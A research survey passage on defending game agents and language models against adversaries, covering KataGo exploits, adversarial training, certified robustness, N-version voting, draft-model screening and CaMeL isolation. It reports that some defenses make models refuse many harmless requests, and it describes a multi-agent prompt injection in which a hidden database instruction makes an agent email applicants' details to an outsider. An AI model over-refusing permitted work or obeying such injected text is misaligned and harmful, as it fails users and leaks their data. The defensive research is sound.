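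| KataGo network | Adversary | KataGo's visits | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before the defense | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | Adapted cyclic | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | Adapted cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Adapted cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| December 2023 | New kind of exploit | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | Adapted cyclic | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024 | Adapted cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |

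In their summary of this trial, Tseng and colleagues report that adapting the adversary raised its win rate from zero to 92 percent, using 8 percent as much compute as the defense. The 8 percent matches the published compute figures for the attack on the May 2024 network, so the 92 percent was presumably at fewer visits than the table shows. The adversary needed about 1,450 GPU days of further training, compared with about 18,400 for KataGo since the defense began. But the hand-made positions accounted for less than 1 percent of KataGo's training games in that time, so the 8 percent understates how much compute the attack took relative to the defense.

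In the new kind of exploit, which does not involve a ring, the adversary gets KataGo to give up two stones for no benefit. KataGo then needs to capture a stone in return, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the move, so a group of the adversary's stones that had seemed lost survives. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network even receives an input marking the moves it forbids. Training the adversary took about 6 percent of the compute used for KataGo's entire training, though the adversary did less well when KataGo searched more.

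In February 2024 the developer added positions from both new adversaries to KataGo's training. The adversary that beat the May 2024 network went back to capturing rings, but larger and more oblong ones.

### Nine rounds of attack and defense

For the second trial, Tseng and colleagues started with the 2022 KataGo network and the original cyclic adversary and trained them in turn for nine rounds. In each round, the network trained until it stopped improving against the latest adversary, and then the adversary trained against the new network. The network played 18 percent of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself to keep its ordinary skill.

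Each network soon won more than 95 percent of its games at 256 visits against the adversary it was training against, and it could usually beat earlier adversaries too. These results did not show whether the last network could withstand adversaries it had not trained against.

| Opponent of the last network | The network's visits | Won by the opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary from the ninth round | 4,096 | 59% |
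| Adversary from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Original 2022 KataGo network | 4,096 | 66% |

The separately trained adversary is closer to what a real attacker would have. It started from an early version of the original adversary and never played the networks from the intermediate rounds. Training it took 5 percent as much compute as training the last network, including KataGo's original training, or about 21 percent of the compute the nine rounds had added. It won often at 512 visits but failed almost completely at 4,096. Another new adversary also won often at 512 visits and did poorly at higher counts. The original adversary's success had quickly carried over to higher visit counts, so the defense did make search more useful.

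The training also made the network somewhat weaker in ordinary play. The original network beat the defended one in 66 percent of games when both used the same number of visits.

In both trials, training against known exploits increased the compute needed for an attack. The adversary that attacked the May 2024 network needed 3,671 GPU days of training, compared with 2,223 for the original adversary, and still won less often at 4,096 visits. Defending against any fixed attack also took relatively little compute, since over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much as training the networks to resist them. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust, if researchers can find ways to produce them with less compute.

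But the networks did not learn the general lesson that large rings can be captured. The adversaries in all nine rounds attacked rings that differed in size, location or the stones inside them. These differences are minor to people, and an amateur could defend against all the variations almost every time. A network that had learned to handle one variation often failed against the next.

### Training against many opponents

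The network faced only one new adversary in each of the nine rounds. The main argument for population-based training is that an agent that trains against many opponents at once cannot do well by countering just one of them. Czempin and Gleave tested this approach in two simple games. In Laser Tag, two players move around a grid and score by hitting each other with a beam. In Simple Push, one player knows which of two landmarks is the real target, and the other has to work it out from the first player's movements.

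In Laser Tag, the researchers trained agents for 25 million steps, either by self-play or against 20 to 80 opponents that differed only in their random starting weights. New adversaries needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to beat the self-play agents, and almost twice as many to beat agents trained against 80 opponents. But training against 80 opponents took about 81 times as much compute as self-play, because every opponent trained for as long as the agent did.

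Adversaries that kept training also outperformed the defended agents on average, so the defense delayed successful attacks without preventing them. The adversaries' average results against the self-play agents, by contrast, got worse after about 20 million steps. Czempin and Gleave suspect that training against self-play agents is less stable.

In Simple Push, training against two opponents protected an agent about as well as training against 16. Czempin and Gleave suggest the number needed may depend more on how many broad strategies a game allows than on how many situations can arise in it. If so, the method might remain practical in more complex environments.

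The Simple Push experiments also showed that an irrelevant input can make an agent exploitable. At first, no adversary could beat the self-play agents. The researchers then let the players send each other messages that had no effect on the rules or the score. A perfect player would ignore the messages, but when 50 were possible, adversaries learned to win.

Other ways of varying the opponents have had mixed results. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, compared four training methods by training a new attacker against each finished agent. Self-play trained against only the latest opponent, fictitious self-play against the average of an opponent's past policies, and PSRO against a mixture drawn from a growing collection of policies. Ding's own method, Nash-DQN, estimates the value of every combination of moves and computes an equilibrium at each step. In the table, lower scores are better,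 and a score above zero in a video game means the attacker beat the agent.

| Game | Self-play | Fictitious self-play | PSRO | Nash-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small random game | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Larger random game | 1.24 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| Slime Volleyball | −0.10 | 0.32 | −0.76 | −0.40 |
| Boxing | 99.48 | 93.68 | 66.89 | −90.25 |
| Double Dunk | 3.80 | 5.92 | 6.96 | −0.54 |
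| Pong | 4.21 | 5.20 | 4.69 | −3.34 |
| Tennis | 4.18 | 2.36 | 2.94 | −0.43 |
| Surround | 1.78 | 1.57 | 1.60 | 0.90 |

Training against past or varied opponents made agents less exploitable in both random games. In the six video games, PSRO did better than self-play in four, and fictitious self-play did better than self-play in three. Both did worse than self-play in Double Dunk and Pong, so adding opponents does not reliably help.

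In boxing, self-play sometimes produced an agent that stayed in a corner to avoid contact. An average opponent might never find it there, but a trained attacker learned to reach it and beat it heavily.

Nash-DQN had the lowest score in seven of the eight games. But the video-game scores come from each method's best model, and a negative score shows only that this attacker failed. When Ding let attackers train longer, Nash-DQN's agent for Double Dunk no longer resisted them well. Computing an equilibrium over every combination of moves is practical with a game controller's few buttons, but not for an agent that can write any text.

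### Retesting defenses for language models

Researchers have also trained language models on jailbreaks and prompt injections. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defenses, three of which trained the model on examples of attacks. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the 12. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defense, the attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12.

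The original tests had usually replayed a fixed collection of old attacks or run a general-purpose automated attack that wasn't adapted to the defense. Old attacks succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time against two defenses that relied on how the prompt was arranged, but an adapted automated search succeeded against both more than 95 percent of the time. In a competition with more than 500 participants, people succeeded in every scenario, though none of the old attacks had worked.

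Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power and, in some tests, full access to the model. They tested whether such an attacker could defeat each defense, not how many resources it would take, so their rates do not show how often ordinary users would suffer a successful attack. A defense that fails under these conditions may still stop a casual attacker, but its original score is weak evidence of what a determined one could do.

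### An attacker that keeps learning

One response is to keep changing the attacker that the model trains against. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) train an attacking model and a defending model at the same time. The attacker rewrites a request while keeping its meaning, and the defender answers it. A third model compares pairs of answers, and the attacker and defender both learn from its choices.

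The attacker succeeds if the defender helps with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one, but not if the defender replies with nonsense. If nonsense counted, the attacker could succeed too easily, and the defender would learn little about telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

The researchers tested the defended models on a fixed collection of jailbreaks and then ran three automated attacks directly against them. The table gives the attack success rate for each set of harmful requests.

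| Model | Fixed jailbreaks | First readable attack | Second readable attack | Attack using unreadable text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 31.6% | 45.0% | 48.8% | 61.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, defended | 4.7% | 7.2% | 10.0% | 25.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 25.0% | 42.5% | 49.0% | 42.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, defended | 7.4% | 9.1% | 12.8% | 24.4% |

The defense helped against every attack, including the unreadable ones excluded from its training. But the defended Qwen model looked about five times as safe against the fixed jailbreaks as it was against the unreadable attack. The three automated attacks developed new prompts for the defended models, but they ran at their default settings. They were not tailored to the defense or given a larger budget, both of which Nasr and colleagues recommend. A determined attacker might therefore do better.

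The attacker's continued learning explains only part of the improvement. On another fixed collection of jailbreaks, the full method cut the success rate against Qwen from 69.6 percent to 8.5 percent. The rate still fell to 16.6 percent when the attacker learned only to write in the right format, not to attack more effectively. The method of generating training text made more difference. The researchers normally used an average of recent versions of each model, and using only the latest version raised the success rate to 49.5 percent.

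The defense also made both models refuse more harmless requests. In one test, Llama's compliance rate fell from 98.8 to 69.9 percent, while Qwen's fell only from 100 to 94.4 percent. A shopping or office agent that refused nearly a third of such requests would frustrate its users.

### Covering more of the likely prompts

Hu and colleagues address the other weakness of adversarial training, its limited examples. A model may withstand an elaborate attack it has trained on and still answer a harmful request that someone has simply reworded. To cover more of the possible prompts, they used a diffusion language model, which can work backward from an answer to prompts that might have led to it. They generated many prompts for each of 100 harmful behaviors and kept the 16 per behavior that worked best against the model they wanted to defend. During training, a second step searched for the most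 damaging changes to the model's internal representation of each prompt.

They then tested the models with five kinds of attack on 100 harmful behaviors from a different collection. They counted a behavior as broken if any attack succeeded.

| Training | Llama-3-8B, behaviors broken | Qwen2.5-14B, behaviors broken |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 100% | 100% |
| Internal changes only | 88% | 93% |
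| Generated prompts only | 88% | not reported |
| Best earlier method | 77% | 75% |
| Generated prompts and internal changes | 36% | 18% |

On Llama, using either half of the method alone left 88 percent of behaviors broken, while using both left 36 percent. The two halves protected against different attacks, so an attacker who could try all five attacks could usually get past either half alone.

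Nearly all the advantage over the best earlier method comes from one of the five attacks, and that attack generates its prompts the same way the new method's training data was generated. On Llama, it succeeded 32 percent of the time against the new method and 77 percent against the earlier one. The other four attacks succeeded at most 8 percent of the time against the new method and at most 4 percent against the earlier one. The test used different harmful behaviors from the training, so the model had not simply memorized the answers. Even so, an attack that finds prompts in another way would be a more convincing test.

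In theory, better coverage should help. Hu and colleagues prove that the average worst-case loss on natural prompts differs from the average on generated prompts by at most 2Mε, where the loss always lies between −M and M, and ε is the average difference between generated and natural prompts on a scale from 0 to 1. If M is 1 and ε is 0.05, the difference is at most 0.1. But nobody knows ε for natural language, and the result only limits the difference in average loss, while an adversary can keep using the one prompt that works.

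The experiments fit the theory. Increasing the number of generated prompts per behavior from one to 16 reduced the success rate of the strongest attack on Llama from 54 to 22 percent. The quality of the prompts also mattered, since using the 16 least effective prompts instead of the 16 most effective raised that attack's success rate from 22 to 61 percent.

This method also made the models refuse more harmless requests. On a test of requests that merely sound dangerous, Llama's score fell from 66 to 46 percent and Qwen's from 75 to 46 percent. Most earlier forms of adversarial training had similar side effects.

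### What certified robustness guarantees

However many attacks a model survives, someone may find another. Certified robustness replaces some of this testing with a mathematical guarantee, usually for a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. For a particular input x, the distance to the nearest input that the classifier F puts in a different category is

r* = inf { ‖x − x′‖ : F(x) ≠ F(x′) }

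A certificate gives a radius r smaller than r*, so no change within that distance can alter the answer, whatever method the attacker uses. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe several ways to calculate such a radius. The most flexible is randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. The radius is

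r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where σ is the amount of noise, p₁ is a cautious low estimate of the leading category's share of the answers, p₂ is a cautious high estimate of the runner-up's share, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into standard deviations of a normal distribution. If σ is 0.5, p₁ is 90 percent and p₂ is 10 percent, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. Because the shares come from a sample, the guarantee holds with high probability, not with certainty.

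A small color image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers, each between 0 and 1. A certificate with a radius of 0.64 covers a change of up to 0.64 in a single number, but only about 0.012 in each if the attacker changes them all equally. The size of the change it covers therefore depends heavily on the kind of attack. It may not cover even a slight rotation that a person would hardly notice.

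A certificate also doesn't show that the answer is correct. A classifier that always gives the same answer would earn a certificate for every input but be useless. If an attacker has already altered an input enough to change the answer, the system may certify the wrong answer. Cullen and colleagues add that attackers who can see the certificates may use them to narrow their search, and recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

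These guarantees are poorly suited to the exploits used against agents. The cyclic adversary beat KataGo with a long series of ordinary moves, and a seller who pays for a place in the top row changes much more of a shopping page than a small radius would cover. Researchers have begun to extend certificates to reinforcement learning and to edits in sequences such as text, but most work still concerns classifiers and small numerical changes to their inputs.

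## Do variety and limits on the agent help?

Adversarial training is meant to remove an exploitable habit. Other defenses are meant to reduce what an adversary gains from the habit without removing it. They include making models less alike, making an agent's choices harder to predict, and restricting what a misled agent can do.

### Making one model unlike the others

If similar models share weaknesses, a developer might protect a model by making it less similar to the rest. Wertheizer and colleagues designed AnchorRep to do this. It compares the model they want to defend with a second model, called the anchor, which stays fixed. Both models read the same prompts, and the method records the activity about halfway through each network. For each model, it then makes a table K showing how alike that activity is for every pair of prompts. The similarity of the two models is

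CKA = HSIC(K₁, K₂) / √(HSIC(K₁, K₁) · HSIC(K₂, K₂))

where HSIC measures how closely two tables match. A value near 1 means that the models organize the prompts in the same way, and a value near 0 means that they organize them differently.

Training lowers this number for harmful prompts. Doing only that can turn ordinary answers into gibberish, so the training also pushes the model to refuse harmful prompts and keeps its handling of harmless prompts close to the original. The training uses 30 harmful prompts and no jailbreaks, and takes 15 to 30 minutes on one graphics processor.

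The researchers tested five older models with about 2,000 jailbreaks, nearly all developed on other models. They also ran five kinds of attack directly against each model, with full access to its weights. The last two columns show averages across those five attacks.

| Model | Transferred attacks, before | Transferred attacks, after | Direct attacks, before | Direct attacks, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
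| Mistral-7B | 36.0% | 1.1% | 73.6% | 41.2% |
| Vicuna-7B | 2.9% | 0.0% | 70.4% | 49.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.5% | 0.4% | 34.8% | 16.8% |
| Phi-3-medium | 1.3% | 0.0% | 57.2% | 48.8% |
| Qwen-1.5-14B | 1.1% | 1.0% | 33.2% | 25.2% |

The evidence that AnchorRep greatly reduces transfer comes from one model, Mistral, because the others were not very vulnerable to transferred attacks before the training. The figures for transferred attacks also depend on the researchers' manual review. An automated judge scored Llama-3 as slightly more vulnerable after the training, up from 2.5 to 2.9 percent. On a separate set of harmful requests, the success rate fell from 11.8 to 2.0 percent for Mistral but rose from 5.4 to 6.4 percent for Qwen.

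Direct attacks still often worked. AnchorRep reduced the success rate in 21 of the 25 combinations of model and attack, but an attack that rephrases the request worked on Mistral 58 percent of the time both with and without AnchorRep.

It is also unclear whether the difference itself protects the model. With the part that pushes Mistral away from the anchor switched off and the rest of the training kept, no transferred attack succeeded. But refusals of harmless requests in an over-refusal test rose by 32.4 percentage points, compared with 4.1 points under the full method. Pushing the models apart therefore seems mainly to have limited the side effects of teaching Mistral to refuse. In another test, using an undefended copy of the model as its own anchor also reduced successful attacks. Changing how a model handles harmful prompts may matter more than making it unlike other models.

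### Several programs and a vote

A user could also run several systems and use the majority answer. Engineers call this N-version programming when the systems are versions of the same program written by separate teams. It works best when the versions fail on different inputs.

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven programmers at two universities, working separately, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. On a million random inputs, the programs failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

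Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives a formula for this problem when one AI system writes code and another checks it. Let b be the chance that the first system makes a particular kind of error in a given situation, and t the chance that the second misses it. The chance that an error gets past both is

P = E[b] · E[t] + Cov(b, t)

where E is the average over all situations and Cov, the covariance, is positive when the same situations are hard for both systems. Suppose that both fail half the time in the hardest 10 percent of situations and never fail otherwise. Each then fails 5 percent of the time on average. If their failures were unrelated, errors would get past both 0.25 percent of the time, but the actual rate is 2.5 percent, ten times as high.

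Ghanem argues that buying the two systems from different companies removes only part of the covariance, because the companies may train on much of the same public data. A conventional program that checks code against fixed rules can be more independent, but only for the errors those rules cover.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the 1986 experiment by asking coding agents from several companies to write the missile program in Python, Rust or Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed an initial test. On a million random inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent.

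Many of the programs made the same geometric error. They had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which requires finding the smallest circle that contains the points. Many instead calculated the circle through all three, which can be larger. The error appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agents.

Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and no group failed more than 419 times. But one program accounted for 10,469 failures, more than half the total. Without it, the average for a single program would have been about 173. Much of the benefit therefore came from outvoting that program.

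The largest study of this kind is Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They had twelve models write programs for 224 contest problems in five languages, and discarded programs that failed three basic tests. They then measured how much of the possible benefit voting achieved:

effectiveness = (reliability with voting − average reliability of one program) / (reliability expected with independent failures − average reliability of one program)

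Reliability here means the share of problems on which a program or voting group of programs passes every test. It averaged 0.88 for a single program and 0.91 for groups of five. The effectiveness was 0.44, which implies that reliability would have reached roughly 0.95 if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, effectiveness was only 0.24. Using different languages helped a little, but different prompts, including one that asked for unconventional solutions, made almost no difference.

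No combination of models was more reliable than the best single model. GPT-OSS alone had a reliability of 0.98, while groups that combined it with GPT-4.1-mini, the strongest pairing, reached 0.97. A user who knows which model is best may therefore do better using it alone, although the study did not include the largest models.

Some of the shortfall may come from the baseline calculation, which treats all of a problem's tests as equally difficult. Jo and colleagues criticized this kind of assumption in work on correlated errors. But programs that seemed to fail in different ways often failed for the same reason. In one problem, 34 faulty programs produced 16 patterns of failure, and most of these patterns came from a single mistaken approach.

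Voting is likely to help less against an adversary than these averages suggest, because an adversary can choose the input. An adversary who finds an input that defeats most of the versions can use it to win the vote every time. Nogueira and colleagues found that failures overlapped more on unusual inputs, such as the largest values a problem allows. On those inputs, the overlap for an average pair of programs was 3.4 standard deviations above chance, compared with 2.0 on ordinary inputs.

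A majority vote among models can even strengthen a habit they share. Estimates from the ACES shopping experiment imply that, if all the products were identical, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash would choose from the top row 77, 74 and 58 percent of the time. If the three chose independently, a majority vote on the row would pick the top one more than 78 percent of the time, which is more often than any of the three would alone.

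### Screening prompts with small models

Developers can also use transfer to their advantage. In *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026) first send each prompt to a draft model several hundred times smaller than the largest models they wanted to protect. The draft model writes 20 answers, which nobody sees, and a safety classifier checks each one. If more than 15 percent are unsafe, the system refuses the request. Otherwise, it passes the prompt to the large model.

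This works because a jailbreak developed for a large model often affects a small one at least some of the time. The draft models almost never gave an unsafe answer to an ordinary request, so even a few unsafe answers are a warning sign. Similarly, attacks that beat robust models in the competition usually worked on weaker ones too.

With the better of two draft models, the classifier missed an average of 32.4 percent fewer jailbreaks than when it read only the prompt. The reduction was 57 percent for attacks that add optimized strings of text to a request, but only 7.7 percent for attacks that use readable prompts.

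The usual alternative is to check the large model's finished answer. The draft models missed fewer attacks on average than this method did, but the advantage was consistent for only one of the three large models, Llama-3. The draft models were also much faster, detecting attacks in 0.4 to 1.4 seconds, while waiting for a full answer took more than five minutes in the slowest case. They added less than 1 percent to the response time for harmless prompts.

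The screen accepted 98 percent of harmless prompts, the same share that the classifier accepted without it. The prompts were ordinary writing, reasoning and knowledge tasks, an easier test than the dangerous-sounding requests that models refused more often after adversarial training.

An attacker could look for a prompt that affects the large model but not the draft model. Cai and colleagues argue that such a prompt would be hard to find because the two models divide text into different units. But they tested older models, and other defenses have failed under adaptive attack, which is a reason for caution. Screening also works only when there is an unsafe answer to detect. A safety classifier would not flag a shopping agent for buying whatever is in the top left corner.

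### Random choices, updates and signs of probing

A rock-paper-scissors player who picks each move at random with equal probability can't be exploited. Randomness can also protect a shopping agent if its software shuffles the products before the model sees them. GPT-4.1 strongly favored products in the top left corner of the page. With shuffling, each of eight identical products would have a 12.5 percent chance of being chosen on average, wherever the shop had placed it.

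If the shop shuffled its products, the agent would keep its habit and still make mistakes because of it, but nobody could profit by paying for a better position. Shuffling discards useful information if the shop ranks products by quality. It also doesn't counter endorsements or persuasive descriptions, which stay with the product wherever it appears.

Choosing a model at random for each task is less promising. Suppose an exploit always works on one of four models and never on the others. If the agent picks among the four at random, each attempt has a 25 percent chance of success, but an adversary who can try ten times has a 94 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

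Randomizing between models can also mean sometimes using a worse one. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, 0.5 percent of attack attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. At those rates, 4.5 percent of attempts would succeed against an agent that used each model half the time, nine times as many as against one that always used Opus.

Frequent updates can make an adversary's knowledge out of date. After an update, Gemini 2.5 Flash favored a different row of the shopping page, and an injected message that had worked on DeepSeek V4 Flash failed on its successor. But neither update was made to test a defense, and other habits, such as inventing package names, have lasted much longer.

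An update also helps only until an attacker finds a new exploit. At Opus 4.5's rate in the competition, that would take about 200 attempts on average. An automated attacker could make that many quickly, while each update may disrupt the people who rely on the agent.

Developers may be able to see this trial and error. The 464 participants made an average of about 585 attempts each, or 31 attempts for every success. If a developer could detect this activity and block each attacker after 50 attempts, and every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would still have a 22 percent chance of succeeding at least once against Opus 4.5 and a 99 percent chance against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Detection is therefore most useful when the model is already robust.

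The organizers invited repeated attempts, so their figures measure how much probing the attacks took but not how well a developer could spot it. Real attackers could spread their attempts over many accounts or practice on a downloaded model, where no developer is watching. In their transfer tests, Wertheizer and colleagues likewise assumed an attacker who never queries the target while developing the attack.

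### Keeping untrusted text from steering the agent

A developer can try to defend against prompt injection by designing the system so that outside text cannot control what the agent does. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes one such design, CaMeL, which Debenedetti and others published in 2025. CaMeL divides the work between two language models.

Suppose a user asks an agent to send a colleague a summary of meeting notes. A planning model receives only this request and writes a short program that fetches the notes, has them summarized and sends the summary. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks security rules before each action. A second model, which cannot use any tools, reads the fetched notes and writes the summary. An instruction hidden in the notes might distort the summary, but it cannot add another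 recipient, because the program was complete before either model received the notes.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all prompt injections on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated agent tasks, with comparable task performance. Peters-Gill and colleagues call the loss of usefulness comparatively modest.

They also found a gap in the protection when several agents work together. In their test, one agent read a database of job applicants, another coordinated the work and a third sent messages. All three used CaMeL, but an instruction hidden in the database still caused the third agent to email the applicants' details to an outsider. The coordinating agent had included text from the database in its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as trusted. Under a mild assumption about what the agents can do, the researchers' analysis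 implies that any such team has this gap if one of its tools returns untrusted data.

Their solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. They compared the designs on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, using five language models.

| Design | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No isolation | 12.9% |
| Each agent uses CaMeL separately | 0.2% |
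| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% |

Attacks on separate CaMeL agents succeeded only 0.2 percent of the time, even though an attack had been shown to get past them. A low attack success rate on a fixed benchmark can therefore hide a serious gap. The case for multi-CaMeL depends more on the argument that its structure closes this gap than on its lowering the rate from 0.2 to 0.0 percent. Multi-CaMeL also completes fewer tasks, but the loss tends to shrink as models become more capable and is modest for the strongest ones.

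The researchers ran these tests without security rules, to study only whether an attacker could change the agents' plans. An attacker who cannot change the plan may still be able to corrupt the data it uses, so CaMeL also allows rules about who may receive which information.

Isolation does not remove an agent's habits of choice. A shopping agent's plan might be to search for headphones, pick the best pair and buy it. A model must still read the listings to choose, and it may favor the top row or an endorsed product. The seller would then profit from the habit even though the agent followed its plan exactly. Preventing such losses requires limits on the action itself, such as a maximum price.

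Ghanem proposes that how much an AI system may do unsupervised should depend on the action's consequences, how reversible it is, how quickly it must happen, how easy the result is to verify and whether an adversary could influence it. By these standards, an agent might buy returnable headphones by itself but need approval for a large bank transfer. But Ghanem warns that a person who reads the AI's verdict before forming an opinion is no longer an independent check. Asking a user to approve an agent's recommendation may therefore give less protection than it seems to.

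### Rules for the market

A marketplace could also change its rules so that an adversary gains nothing by exploiting an agent's habit. In the Magentic Marketplace experiments, agents usually accepted whichever offer arrived first. A marketplace could hold all offers until a deadline and then show them together, much as governments open sealed bids for public contracts. Businesses would then have no advantage from replying a few seconds sooner.

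A deadline alone might replace one habit with another, since several models favored particular positions even in a plain text list. The marketplace should therefore also shuffle the offers for each customer. Three equally good offers would then each be chosen a third of the time on average.

Waiting has drawbacks, especially for a customer with a burst pipe, and a fast reply can be a sign of good service. The Magentic study measured how much replying first helped but did not test whether a deadline would remove that advantage, so the case for this rule is inferred from the agents' habit of favoring the first reply.

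Researchers have tested other market rules in the simulations described earlier. Enforced guarantees reduced sellers' deception in Lei and colleagues' study, and ranking products by quality kept tailored descriptions from hurting buyers in Affonso's model.

Package registries could also extend PyPI's ban on certain names to those that several models invent most often. A few shared names made up a large part of the mentions in Churilov's study, so a short list could prevent many of the possible attacks. The registries would have to update it as models change.

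### How the defenses compare

| Defense | What it can stop | Main cost | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnchorRep | Jailbreaks developed on other models | More refusals for some models; tuning for each model | Moderate for Mistral, weak for models that already resisted transfer |
| Voting among several versions | Errors that most versions do not share | Running every version | Good for accidental errors in code, little for deliberate attacks |
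| Screening with draft models | Jailbreaks that also affect a small model | A slight delay | Moderate, but from older models |
| Shuffling options | Profit from controlling their order | Loss of any useful ranking | Strong in theory, indirect for real markets |
| Frequent updates | Exploits that depend on one version | Disruption for users | Indirect and mixed |
| Detecting probes | Attackers who must practice on the target | Monitoring users and perhaps blocking honest ones | Indirect |
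| Isolating untrusted text | Injected instructions that change the agent's plan | Fewer completed tasks | Strong for injections, none for habits of choice |
| Limits on spending and permissions | Losses above the limit | Less freedom for the agent | Strong by design, but only for actions the limits cover |
| Deadlines for offers | Profit from replying first | Waiting | Reasoning only |

Some of these defenses work well together. Isolation can keep a shopping agent from following instructions on a product page, shuffling can remove the benefit of buying a particular position on that page, and a price limit can cap the damage from attacks that still succeed. Adding a second defense of the same kind may help much less. Two screens built on similar language models are likely to miss some of the same attacks, for the same reason that programs from different coding agents drew the wrong circle.
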